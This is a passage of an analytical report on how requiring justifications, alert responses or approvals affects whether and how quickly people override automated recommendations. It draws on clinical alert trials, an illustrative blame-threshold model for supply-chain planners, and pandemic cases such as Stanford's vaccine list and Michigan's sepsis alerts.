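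Requiring a planner to justify only her overrides, as Amazon does with its vendor managers, can make following the software feel safer. She can guess that her managers want her to follow it, because they ask for reasons only when she disagrees, and she can avoid their questions by accepting its figure. If they instead asked her to explain a sample of all her decisions, including the recommendations she had accepted, she would have to be able to say why 100 fans was right even if she had followed the software.

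This is an inference from the results of Skitka and colleagues and of Lerner and Tetlock, none of whom compared these two rules in a planning department. Whether it holds also depends on how managers use the explanations. A manager who punishes every failed override will teach planners to avoid overriding, whatever the official policy on accuracy.

### Trust, workload and habit

Trust, workload and habit could also explain why people accept recommendations.

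These three explanations do not fit the evidence from Kentucky well. The risk scores were the same before and after the law, so judges had no new reason to trust them. Release rates rose as soon as the law took effect, which is too fast for a habit to have formed. It is also hard to see why workload would have changed decisions for defendants with a score of 13 but not for those with 14. Duty or the need to give a reason, rather than blame, could still explain the change.

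In Poland all three explanations remain possible, but trust in the software looks like the weakest. Flaszyńska reports a 2016 government survey of 327 job centres in which 44.6% said that profiling did not help them direct assistance better, and 80.1% wanted the rules changed. But many of the complaints were about the limited help that each profile allowed. A clerk could think the scheme was bad and still agree that the software had put someone in the right profile under its rules.

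Workload is a better-supported explanation. It fits the very short interviews, and AlgorithmWatch put it first among the reasons. It would also explain why corrections were rarest in the early period, when clerks had the most people to process. But the published rates could also reflect clerks becoming bolder as they learned that a correction seldom got them into trouble.

Habit probably mattered more over time. Flaszyńska says that profiling became a routine procedure. That could have made clerks less likely to question a result, but corrections apparently rose, which suggests that clerks did not simply stop disagreeing.

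These reasons also reinforce one another. A planner with 300 orders to clear has little time to gather evidence to defend an override, so a heavy workload makes overriding both slower and riskier for her. If she lets most doubtful orders through, she gets little practice at making a case against the software. And because the planners around her are doing the same, anyone who overrides stands out more.

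## Does making overrides harder reduce them, and does it delay action?

In Kentucky and Poland, the requirement to give a reason came with other changes, so we can't tell how much it deterred people by itself. Medicine allows a cleaner test because researchers can change the prescribing software for a random half of clinicians so that going against its advice takes more effort. The software records every order, and patients' records show what happened afterwards.

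Three trials tested whether adding a step would reduce how often clinicians overrode automated advice against a prescription by prescribing anyway. Requiring clinicians only to respond to an alert had no detectable effect. Asking for a written reason reduced overrides, as did blocking the order until the clinician made a phone call, but the block also delayed treatment that some patients needed.

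### A written reason in the patient's record

Clinicians often prescribe antibiotics for illnesses such as colds and flu, which the drugs do not cure. Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, tested three ways to reduce this over 18 months with 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. When some of these clinicians prescribed an antibiotic against guidance, the software asked them for a written justification, which would be visible in the patient's record. The other two methods were on-screen suggestions of alternative treatments and a monthly email comparing clinicians' prescribing with that of the best performers.

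Among clinicians who had to justify themselves, inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% of visits, or 18 percentage points. But it also fell in the control group, from 24.1% to 13.1%, or 11 points. Some improvement was likely without any prompt, because all the clinicians were volunteers and had received education about the guidelines. The estimated effect of requiring a justification is therefore the difference between the two falls, 7 points. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, a 2020 review, gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 9.1 points.

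The subtraction assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the justification prompt, which is reasonable because the researchers assigned them at random. On that assumption, the first group would have ended at about 12.2% instead of 5.2%, so the prompt prevented more than half of the inappropriate prescriptions that would otherwise have remained.

An earlier pilot shows how misleading the 18-point fall would be without a control group. In *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (2016), the rate across all participants fell from 24.7% to 5.2%, but the researchers found no significant link between the fall and any of the three methods. The pilot was small, and its estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large benefit or a large harm. It doesn't contradict the main trial, but it leaves the case for written justifications resting mostly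 on that one study.

The effect faded after the researchers switched the prompts off. Linder, Meeker and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care*, followed the clinicians for another 12 months and 7,489 visits. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* reports the rates, which come from a statistical model and so differ a little from those in the original trial:

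| Group | When the interventions ended | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Written justification | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| Comparison with peers | 4.8% | 6.3% |

The gap between the justification group and the control group shrank from 8.1 points to 1.6 and was no longer statistically significant. Only the peer comparison group still did significantly better than the controls. Linder and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have quickly noticed when the prompts disappeared, while the monthly comparisons may have made careful prescribing part of how they saw themselves. Northwestern Feinberg School of Medicine's *Exploring Interventions to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse* (2017) concludes that these methods work if clinics keep using them.

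The prompt seems to have changed what clinicians did more than what they believed. If so, a company that drops a justification requirement could expect some of the lost overrides to return, although we can't tell how quickly from these annual figures.

Two features of the trial limit what we can learn about planners. Clinicians had to write something and knew that others could read it, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the effort of writing and how much from being observed. The trial also looked only at illnesses for which antibiotics are inappropriate, so nearly every override that the prompt prevented was a bad one, and the trial could not show whether the same prompt would have discouraged good ones.

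### A response on the screen

People who take the blood thinner warfarin bleed more easily if they also take anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) tested whether a more demanding alert would stop hospital clinicians from ordering the two together. The trial ran from August 2006 to December 2007 and included 1,963 clinicians.

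The control group saw a passive alert, a message box that needed no answer. The other group saw a new alert that made the prescriber pause and enter a specific reason for overriding it, according to the trial's registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Warfarin and Non-Steroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs (NSAID) Customized Alert*. The researchers expected this to make the combination of warfarin and an NSAID significantly less common.

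The trial found no sign that the new alert reduced inappropriate orders, though it can't rule out a modest reduction. Clinicians gave up the order after 25% of the new alerts (114 of 464) and 28% of the passive ones (154 of 560). After adjustment, the odds of an inappropriate order were 1.22 times as high with the new alert (confidence interval 0.69 to 2.16).

One likely explanation is that clinicians see too many alerts to think about each. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* reports that software generates alerts for 6% to 8% of orders, and that clinicians immediately dismiss up to 95% of these alerts. Someone who has learned to click past a warning can probably learn to type a few words just as automatically. Giving a reason then adds only a moment's work, unless the clinician expects somebody to read it.

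### A block that required a phone call

Warfarin also interacts with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, and patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Pharmacists in the same hospital system already phoned clinicians who ordered the two together, but some clinicians still went ahead. *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (Strom, Schinnar and Aberra, 2010) reports a trial of a much stronger measure.

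A *hard stop* is a software block that prevents an action until a set condition is met. The researchers called theirs a "nearly" hard stop because clinicians had two ways past it, which Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects*, describe:

- phone the pharmacy, which would explain how to process the order;
- enter in the alert window that the antibiotic was to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, an infection that threatens people with weak immune systems.

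Clinicians used the second route for only seven alerts. Penn Medicine, the health system that ran the trial, described the way past the block as deliberately inconvenient.

The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to the block or to the usual phone call from a pharmacist. Both groups might discuss the same order with the same pharmacist, but in the control group the pharmacist had to call, and the order stood unless someone changed it. With the block, the clinician had to call or the order failed.

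After 57.2% of the blocks (111 of 194), clinicians did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes, compared with 13.5% in the control group (20 of 148 cases that would have triggered the alert). The 10-minute limit may somewhat overstate the block's effect, since it would miss a control clinician who cancelled an order after a pharmacist phoned half an hour later. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily, although the two groups still differed at the end.

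The trial ended early because four patients did not get needed treatment on time. One waited three days for the antibiotic. Another, who was critically ill, did not receive it as a preventive treatment. Two others got their warfarin late, one by a day and the other by three. The researchers found no infection or blood clot in the patients' records that the delays could have caused.

The hospitals' ethics board nevertheless judged the delays serious enough to stop the trial in February 2007, after about six months. In an interview for HealthExec's *CPOE hard-stop alerts have limitations*, Strom recalled that the board had originally objected to the trial because it thought the block was so obviously useful that withholding it from the control group might be unethical. The board allowed the trial on condition that the researchers monitored patients every month, which is how they found the delays.

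International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports that David Bates, a physician who wrote an editorial about the trial, thought the delay put patients who missed the antibiotic at greater risk than the drug combination would have. The antibiotic is the best available treatment for some serious infections. Strom told the same outlet that the clinicians had probably been distracted partway through the order and never phoned the pharmacy. If he is right, the delay came from the missed call rather than the time a call takes, and it lasted until somebody noticed that the patient had not received the drug.

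The trial counted a desired response when a clinician dropped the combination after realising it was dangerous, but also when one meant to call the pharmacy and forgot. The block may have prevented some bleeding, but Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether this benefit outweighed the harm from delays. To find out, researchers would have to review what happened to the patients who went on to receive both drugs.

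The block's alerts concerned only 52 patients, so the four who had a delay were about one in 13. We can't compare this rate with the control group's because the researchers looked specifically for problems that the block had caused.

### How far the trials can be compared

| | Light: response to an alert | Visible: written justification | Heavy: near-hard stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| To override, the clinician had to | enter a reason | write a reason for the patient's record | phone the pharmacy or enter one permitted reason |
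| The control group had | a passive alert | no prompt | a phone call from a pharmacist |
| Result | 25% of orders dropped, against 28% | inappropriate prescribing 7 points lower than the trend implied | 57.2% not reordered in 10 minutes, against 13.5% |

In the table, heavier requirements go with fewer overrides, but they may not be the cause. The two warfarin trials are the best evidence that they are, because both took place in the same hospital system, started in the same month and involved similar numbers of clinicians. Even so, clinicians may have taken one warning more seriously than the other. Strom told Penn Medicine that the interaction between warfarin and the antibiotic was one of the very few that research had shown to matter.

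The antibiotic trial's 7 points cannot be compared with the gap of nearly 44 points in the near-hard-stop trial, because the results measure different things. The antibiotic trial also took place in primary care and began about five years after the warfarin trials. A patient with a cold can safely go without an antibiotic, whereas a hospital patient may urgently need one.

The comparison does show that asking for a reason can have very different effects. The alert on anti-inflammatory drugs and the antibiotic prompt both let clinicians proceed once they had responded, but only the antibiotic prompt reduced prescribing. This may be because other people could read the reasons clinicians gave, as the experiments on blame would lead us to expect. The education that came with the prompt may also explain the difference, as may the clinicians having volunteered.

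### What the wider research adds

Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, reviewed 69 studies of prescribing alerts and found better prescribing in 58 of them (84%). Prescribing improved in 50 of the 56 studies that compared it before and after an alert or followed it over time, but in only 8 of the 13 randomised trials. The antibiotic pilot suggests this is because prescribing can improve a great deal for other reasons, and researchers without a control group may credit the alert.

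The review also shows that a trial can be counted as a success even if it caused delays. Fewer than a sixth of the studies reported what happened to patients. The eight favourable trials include the near-hard-stop trial because it changed prescribing, even though an ethics board stopped it.

Alerts designed to stop a habit may be less effective than alerts in general. *The role of electronic health records systems in de-implementing low-value care*, a December 2025 review, covered 28 studies of alerts meant to reduce practices such as unnecessary tests and antibiotics, and only 12 of the studies had favourable results.

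The best summary of research on hard stops is a Yale team's review of 32 articles. According to TechTarget's description of the review, four studies compared hard stops directly with soft stops, which let the user proceed after acknowledging the alert and giving a reason. Hard stops worked better in three studies and made no difference in the fourth. But none of the studies compared how often the two kinds of alert led to harm, so we can't tell from the review whether the delays in Philadelphia were unusual.

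The Yale review also found that hard stops encouraged workarounds. In one study, clinicians avoided a form because it contained hard stops. In another, the researchers suspected that users were entering false data to stay below the threshold that triggered a block. If planners respond similarly, a tougher rule will reduce recorded overrides more than actual ones and corrupt the data that the software uses for its next recommendation.

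### Experiments with AI advice

Most of the medical trials tested fixed warnings. More recent experiments use advice from AI, but they vary the social setting or the display rather than the effort needed to justify an override.

Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, ran an online experiment in which participants who worried about how others would see them disregarded AI advice and performed worse, even though no money depended on the impression they made. Liel and Zalmanson (2025), by contrast, argue in *Turning Off Your Better Judgment* that people may follow an algorithm against their own judgment because their workplace treats it as legitimate.

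These findings are consistent if people adjust their decisions to suit their audience, as Lerner and Tetlock's review describes. A planner who wants to look skilled may change orders to show that she isn't just clicking "approve". The antibiotic prompt made clinicians more likely to follow guidance, since anyone who read their justification could see that they had gone against it. A justification requirement would probably deter planners less in a department that admires independent judgment.

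Whether making overrides harder is harmful depends on which overrides it prevents. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode AI advice in 30.5% of trials. They rejected correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. A rule that stopped half of each kind would have prevented about ten mistakes and about five corrections per 100 trials, a net gain if all errors were equally serious. The experiment did not test such a rule, but it did test more informative displays, which led people to follow correct advice more often but did not detectably improve their ability to spot wrong advice.

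By the same arithmetic, the rule can do more harm than good in a disruption. If a port closes and the software is wrong on most of the orders from that port, a rule that stops half of all overrides will mostly stop overrides that would have corrected errors.

In all three medical trials, overriding the advice took extra work, while clinicians who followed it had nothing to explain. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends asking people to document a reason whether they agree or disagree with AI. This would make the paperwork equal but add work to every routine order, and the medical trials didn't test whether people would then override more.

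### What carries over to planners

The three requirements resemble rules that planners already face. The response to the alert is like a reason code, the antibiotic prompt is like a written explanation that a manager will read, and the phone call to the pharmacy is like a supervisor's approval. It would be unwise to apply the percentages to planners, but some of the lessons should hold.

A company can probably collect reason codes without deterring many overrides, as long as planners don't expect the codes to get them into trouble. This is a cautious reading of one trial with a wide margin of error, and it would no longer hold if managers began using the codes to rank planners. Written explanations that other people read are more likely to reduce overrides, which may be what the company wants where the software is usually right.

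Approval rules need more care. Strom recommended hard stops only where blocking the order is the only acceptable option, such as when a clinician prescribes the acne drug isotretinoin, which causes birth defects, to a pregnant woman. The block on warfarin and the antibiotic did not meet this standard, because some patients need both. Few blocks on planners would meet it either. For example, a rule against raising an order above the recommendation would be wrong whenever the software had counted a shipment that would never arrive.

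An unfinished override can also be harder to notice in planning software than in the hospital's system. In the hospital, the patient got no drug, and a nurse or doctor could eventually notice. If a planner tries to order 210 fans, can't reach her manager and turns to something else, the software may still send the original order for 100 at the scheduled time. The purchasing record then looks normal, and the mistake may go unnoticed until the warehouse runs out.

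For the same reason, a company could badly underestimate the delay its approval rule causes if it measures only how quickly managers answer requests. If Strom's explanation is right, the hospital's delays came from calls that clinicians never made, which would not appear in any record of the pharmacy's response times. The company would also have to look for orders that planners started to change and then abandoned.

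## How can a small cost of overriding become a long delay in a crisis?

A cost of overriding causes delay when it makes a planner wait for stronger evidence. News of a disruption usually arrives bit by bit, so a planner who overrides only when she is 80% sure that a recommendation is wrong will act later than one who overrides at 20%, even if both receive the same news at the same time. Delay also builds up when thousands of items need changing at once, or when planners feel they can make only a limited number of overrides.

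No published study appears to have timed this kind of delay among planners, but we can work out how it would arise and compare that reasoning with what companies and hospitals did in the pandemic.

### How a planner's threshold turns into days

The model below is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. It adds the procedural cost to the earlier comparison of expected blame, and it uses four quantities:

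- *p* is the probability that the recommendation is wrong;
- *c* is the procedural cost of an override;
- *b* is the blame for overriding a correct recommendation;
- *f* is the blame for following a wrong one.

The last three are in the same units and measure how much each outcome matters to the planner.

If she follows the recommendation, her expected cost is *pf*. If she overrides it, she pays *c* for certain and also risks *b*, so her expected cost is *c* + (1 − *p*)*b*. Overriding is the cheaper choice for her when

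*pf* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*b*

Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(*b* + *f*) > *c* + *b*, so she overrides when

*p* > (*c* + *b*) / (*b* + *f*)

The right-hand side is her override threshold. If *c* is at least *f*, the threshold is 1 or more and she never overrides, because even when she is certain of the error, the paperwork is at least as bad for her as the blame for letting it through.

The organisation has its own threshold. Suppose that during a strike it loses 1 from a needless override and 4 from a missed one. It gains from an override when 4*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 0.2. If the planner has *c* = 0.2, *b* = 3 and *f* = 1, her threshold is 3.2 / 4 = 0.8.

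On day 0 she thinks there is a 5% chance that the fan order is wrong. Each day brings a little more evidence, such as a late truck or an unanswered call to the supplier, and each piece doubles the odds of an error:

| Day | Odds that the order is wrong | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| 1 | 2 to 19 | 10% |
| 2 | 4 to 19 | 17% |
| 3 | 8 to 19 | 30% |
| 4 | 16 to 19 | 46% |
| 5 | 32 to 19 | 63% |
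| 6 | 64 to 19 | 77% |
| 7 | 128 to 19 | 87% |

The organisation would want her to override on day 3, but she does so on day 7. Changing her costs changes the date:

| Procedural cost *c* | Blame for a needless override *b* | Threshold | She acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 | 0.80 | day 7 |
| 0 | 3 | 0.75 | day 6 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.36 | day 4 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.20 | day 3 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 0.975 | day 10 |

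With these numbers, abolishing the form shortens the wait by one day, while cutting the blame shortens it by three. But the form can matter far more when the planner expects little blame for following the software, because the wait grows without limit as *c* approaches *f*. If following the software protects her reputation almost completely, *f* is close to zero, and a ten-minute form may be enough to stop her from overriding at all.

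The length of the delay also depends on how quickly the evidence grows. The planner needs odds of 4 to 1 and the organisation only 1 to 4, so the odds must rise 16-fold to get from its threshold to hers. If each day's news raised the odds by only 20%, they would pass the organisation's threshold on day 9 and hers on day 24, and her reluctance would cause a harmful delay of 15 days. If the supplier sent an email confirming the strike, the odds might pass both thresholds within the hour, and the same reluctance would do almost no harm.

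Deadlines can lengthen the delay further. The fan warehouse orders once a week. If this week's order goes out on day 5, a planner who decides on day 3 can correct it. One who decides on day 7 has to wait for the next order on day 12, so hesitating for four days delays the correction by seven.

A planner would understandably want to wait. On day 3 the probability of an error is 30%, so about seven in ten overrides made then would be needless. A company that wants its planners to act that early has to accept that they will usually be wrong.

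The model may overstate how well the planner judges evidence. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment*, a study of perishable goods at an upmarket European chain, finds that staff cut the software's proposed order in 15% of cases when the product had not recently run out and in 21% when it had. They raised the order in 6% and 4% of cases respectively. The study's explanation is that people mistake the sales made before the shelf emptied for total demand. A planner who makes this mistake sees an empty shelf and thinks the order is less likely to be too small, so she may never reach even the organisation's threshold.

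Blame may also change during the crisis. As shelves empty, managers may become angrier with planners who did nothing, which would raise *f* and make the override happen sooner. Or managers may decide that nobody could have seen the crisis coming, which would lower *f* and delay the override.

### When thousands of items go wrong together

Overrides can take days even when the planner has no doubts and fears no blame. Suppose a port closes, 2,000 items need a new quantity, and each override takes three minutes. The overrides would take 100 hours in total. One planner working eight hours a day would need 12.5 days, and a team of five would need 2.5 days.

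A list of 2,000 items is plausible. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* covers 19,417 item-store combinations from five supermarkets, an average of nearly 3,900 per store. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* notes that staff handle hundreds of products a day. In its data, they changed about 21% of 11,343 proposed orders.

A crisis can quickly raise the share of orders that planners need to override. *New study provides insights into how retailers have responded to COVID-19* (2020) describes a survey of 105 senior retail executives by the University of Warwick and the software company Blue Yonder, which found that demand had fluctuated for 75% to 80% of products. Not all of those products would have needed an override, but if they had, a team used to changing a fifth of its orders would have had nearly four times as many to change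 while illness and quarantine were keeping people away from work.

The harm the queue does depends on the order in which planners work through it. If the planner goes down the list alphabetically, the average item waits 50 hours, or more than six working days. If she can sort it by the size of the likely shortage, she can fix the worst orders on the first morning and leave the trivial ones until last. To sort it this way, she has to know which orders are worst, and the software's forecasts are a poor guide to that once they have failed.

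Approval rules add a second queue. If a manager spends one minute on each of the 2,000 changes, approving them takes another 33 hours, and the manager also has to manage the crisis. The planners could finish their part in two and a half days and still have most of their overrides awaiting approval. Bulk uploads and changes to shared settings, described earlier, can remove much of this work, but only where many items need the same correction.

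A longer list also makes people more selective, because three minutes spent on one item can't be spent on another. In the model, *c* rises for every item as the list grows. A planner who would have corrected a doubtful order in a quiet week may reasonably let it through when 1,999 others are waiting.

### When overrides are in short supply

Planners may also hold back because they expect to need an override later. An automation target can have this effect. If a company wants 95% of orders to go out unchanged, a planner with 300 orders can change at most 15 and still meet the target. A manager may also tolerate only a limited number of overrides.

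In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) work out how a person should use such an allowance. Their decision-maker has *K* overrides to last *T* periods. In each period, two households compete for one place in a housing programme. The default rule gives it to the household in greater need, and an override gives it to the other one. The decision-maker can see how much more good, if any, an override would do, and must either use one now or save it for later.

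The best policy is a threshold rule. She should override only if today's gain is at least as large as the value of keeping the override for later. To find that value, compare the total benefit she can expect from the remaining periods if she keeps all her overrides with the total if she has one fewer. With *τ* periods left, including this one, and *k* overrides in hand, the threshold is

*V*(*τ* − 1, *k*) − *V*(*τ* − 1, *k* − 1)

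where *V* is the expected total under the best policy.

When a planner has one override and two days in which to use it, she would use it on the second day for any gain, because she can't save it any longer. Saving it on the first day is therefore worth the second day's expected gain, and she should use it on the first day only if the gain is at least that large.

Suppose there are two departments where an override would help on half of all days, and a helpful override gains 10 on average. In the steady department, it always gains 10. In the volatile one, it gains 2 nine times out of ten and 82 the other time. Tomorrow's expected gain is 5 in both departments. The steady planner should therefore use her override today if it helps at all, which it does half the time. The volatile planner should pass up a gain of 2, because it is less than the 5 she can expect tomorrow, and override only for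 a gain of 82, which is available today only 5% of the time. Her manager might think she is timid, although she is following the best policy.

This is why rare large gains favour waiting. In Pokharel and colleagues' simulations of the two-period case, the chance of using the override in the first period was about 35% when the possible gains were nearly equal, but under 1% in the most extreme distribution.

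They also prove that the scale of the gains does not affect how often the decision-maker overrides. If every possible gain becomes 100 times larger, the value of saving an override for later grows by the same factor. So if a crisis made every error ten times as harmful, now and in all later periods, that alone would not give a planner with a fixed allowance of overrides a reason to use them faster.

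Real disruptions don't fit well with the model's assumption that each period's gain is drawn independently from the same distribution. A port closure makes hundreds of overrides valuable on one morning. A planner who recognises it as the exceptional event she was saving her overrides for should use them immediately. But if she has 15 overrides and 200 orders are wrong, 185 wrong orders will still go out. A planner who doesn't recognise it will keep saving her overrides while the wrong orders go out.

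Pokharel and colleagues compare the model with records of homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014, when caseworkers placed households either in emergency shelter or in transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more support. The caseworkers used their own judgment, without a formal scoring tool, so the researchers had to create a default. They trained a small decision tree on 34 household characteristics and counted a placement as an override if it differed from the tree's prediction.

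Caseworkers' decisions varied with the supply of transitional housing. After a week in which more households than usual had left transitional housing, caseworkers were less likely to send a household to a shelter when the tree predicted transitional housing. An increase of 4.4 departures (one standard deviation) was associated with 19% lower odds of this override. The odds of the opposite override, choosing transitional housing when the tree predicted a shelter, were 10% higher, though the evidence for that is weaker. Both changes are consistent with people overriding more readily when doing so is less burdensome, but also with the simpler explanation that scarcity limits what caseworkers can do. According to the paper, its data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

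The timing of overrides suggests, if anything, that they were not being saved for later. The odds of an override were 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and overrides were more common in October, when the federal financial year begins, than in most other months. The model predicts early use of overrides when gains are fairly even, but weekend staffing or a different mix of cases on Mondays could produce the same pattern.

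The records don't show how much good an override did, how many overrides caseworkers thought they could use, or whether anyone waited longer for housing as a result. Rationing is therefore a plausible reason for planners to delay, but no one has yet observed planners delaying for this reason.

### What happened to forecasts in spring 2020

A real delay has up to three parts. *Detection* lasts until someone has enough evidence that the organisation would want an override. *Reluctance* lasts from then until the person decides to override. *Approval* lasts until the change takes effect. In the worked example, detection lasted three days, reluctance lasted four days and approval was immediate.

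Detection was a problem in the first months of the pandemic. Heaven (2020), in *How Consumers' Weird Pandemic Buying Behavior Is Messing Up AI Models*, reports that products related to COVID-19 took less than a week at the end of February to fill Amazon's top ten search terms in several countries. Models trained on earlier shopping could not keep up. Bulk orders disrupted the automated inventory system at a company that supplied sauces and condiments to Indian retailers, and the company had to call in a consultancy.

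The clearest example of a corrected order comes from The Verge's *The algorithms big companies use to manage their supply chains don’t work*, published in April 2020. After a product's sales at a large retailer rose by 40% in March, the retailer placed a huge order for April. The product's maker knew that demand had already collapsed again and warned the retailer, which changed its order. The retailer noticed the collapse late, since it heard about it from the maker, but there is no sign that it hesitated once it knew. The head of an analytics firm that worked with the maker told the story without giving dates, so we can't tell how long any of this took.

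A Walmart supply chain manager told The Verge that he and his colleagues were already checking their software's recommendations more often. At the clothing retailer Stitch Fix, software suggests items and human stylists decide what to send. Pressman (2020), in *A.I. algorithms had to change when COVID-19 changed consumer behavior*, reports that sales of leggings and similar clothes rose by 350% in one quarter, and that the stylists had to anticipate what customers wanted because the algorithms were behind. Rejecting a suggestion is an ordinary part of a stylist's job, so *c* and *b* should both be low. The stylists' response fits the model, but Stitch Fix gave no figures on how quickly they responded, and there is no similar retailer with stricter rules to compare it with.

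In the Warwick survey, 58% of retailers said they had needed a high degree of manual intervention. This is some evidence that planners were not too frightened to touch the software. However, the answers came from senior executives, who reported how much intervention there had been. The survey did not ask planners how soon they stepped in, or how many changes they wanted to make but didn't. The next section uses evidence from Alibaba's buyers in lockdown to examine whether manual corrections improve results.

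Amazon would be the most interesting case because of its rule on justifying overrides. Gizmodo reported that in March 2020 the company struggled to give priority to essential goods, and that deliveries that normally took one or two days arrived several days late. Overloaded warehouses could have caused these delays as easily as planners' hesitation, and Gizmodo did not report that anyone had wanted to override an order and held back.

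### Who knew about Stanford's vaccine list, and when?

In December 2020, Stanford Medicine used an algorithm to decide which of its staff should get the first 5,000 doses of a COVID-19 vaccine. The resulting list included only seven of its roughly 1,300 residents and fellows, doctors in training who were treating COVID-19 patients. ProPublica's *Only Seven of Stanford’s First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020) quoted a chief resident's email, which explained that residents had no assigned location to enter into the calculation because they rotate between units, and that their youth also counted against them.

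The accounts differ on when the hospital's leaders knew:

- On Tuesday 15 December, according to a letter from the chief residents, leaders identified the error and decided not to revise the list before its release.
- On Thursday 17 December, the list came out. Niraj Sehgal, the chief medical officer, later said that the lists had been meant for review but that people had taken them as final, and that leaders began correcting course that morning.
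- On Friday 18 December, vaccinations began and residents protested. Stanford changed its approach the same evening, according to Government Technology's *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line*.

The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020) reported that Sehgal would not say whether leaders had known of an error before Thursday. The time between detection and a new approach was about three days if the residents are right, or about a day and a half if Sehgal's account is complete.

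The problem was certainly noticed late. Mary Leonard, who chaired the paediatrics department, wrote that the algorithm placed most residents within the first 10,000 doses, but leaders had not realised that almost none would be within the first 5,000. Counting the residents on the list would have revealed this. The journalist Karen Hao pointed out in Marketplace's *Algorithms for vaccine distribution have a weakness* (2021) that no residents had helped design the process and that staff had no way to give feedback once it was running. According to Palo Alto Online's *Stanford's resident doctors largely cut out of first COVID-19 vaccinations* (2020), residents did contact the vaccine task force, but it allegedly left the list unchanged.

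If leaders decided on Tuesday to leave a known error in place, that would be the closest the pandemic record comes to showing reluctance to override, but nobody has shown that fear of blame was the reason. Sehgal told residents that a second vaccine was about to arrive and that there would soon be enough for everyone, so leaders may have thought that the mistake would delay residents' vaccinations only briefly. In a Friday apology reported in The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine passes over front-line residents, fellows in initial vaccine allocation* (2020), leaders admitted that they "should have acted more swiftly" but did not explain why they hadn't.

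Blaming the algorithm gave the leaders little protection. Ziad Obermeyer, a Berkeley researcher who studies bias in medical algorithms, told the San Francisco Chronicle that no one should hide behind an error in an algorithm they had designed. By Friday, following the list had become much more embarrassing than changing it. In the model, this is a sharp rise in *f*, which lowers the threshold. The protest also gave leaders new information about how strongly residents felt, so the quick change that evening doesn't prove that embarrassment was the cause.

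Once leaders had decided, they moved fast. They asked department heads to name the people at highest risk, and by Monday night more than 600 residents and fellows had been vaccinated. Without waiting for a new list, Mary Hawn, who chaired the surgery department, emailed colleagues with first-wave appointments and asked each to bring a resident to take the vaccine in their place. Slow approval therefore explains little of the delay after Friday, although it could have contributed earlier in the week.

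### Michigan's sepsis alerts

The University of Michigan's hospitals used software called the Epic Sepsis Model to warn staff about patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that the hospitals paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting their first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said they were getting too many alerts.

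A gap of three or four weeks sounds like a long delay, but the problem took most of that time to develop. Across the 24 hospitals in the study, the number of alerts barely changed at first:

| Time | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Alerts as a share of patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
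| One week later | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks later | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks later | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Four weeks later | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |

A hospital could have noticed a change sooner by dividing its alerts by its number of patients, since the alert count alone would have shown little wrong for the first two weeks. These are totals for all 24 hospitals, but Wong and colleagues found that Michigan's pause coincided with the rise in alerts. New America's *Algorithms Couldn't Predict How the Pandemic Would Affect Our Lives* (2022) says that the overload came to light months into the pandemic, which does not fit these dates. Wong and colleagues, some of whom worked at Michigan, are the better source.

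So the pause seems to have come fairly soon after the nurses' workload jumped. In *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Piatek quotes Karandeep Singh, who heads the committee that oversees such software at Michigan, as saying nurses had reported alerts at levels that "felt untenable". Neither source gives the date of the first complaint or the time the hospital took to decide, so we can't distinguish reluctance from slow approval.

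A single decision could stop every alert, which helped because nobody had to override them one at a time. The nurses also had little to fear from reporting the problem, since they were asking the organisation to change the software and did not have to defend a different judgment about any one patient. It is unclear whether the pause was the right choice, because the study did not test the alerts' accuracy. After hospitals cancelled routine operations, the remaining patients were sicker on average, so some of the extra warnings may have been correct.

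### Why planners' hesitation is hard to time

A company can measure how long the approval stage takes if its software records when planners ask for permission and when their changes take effect. But the software does not record what planners believe, so the company cannot tell reluctance from late detection. A planner who overrides a recommendation on day 7 may have known it was wrong since day 3 or found out that morning.

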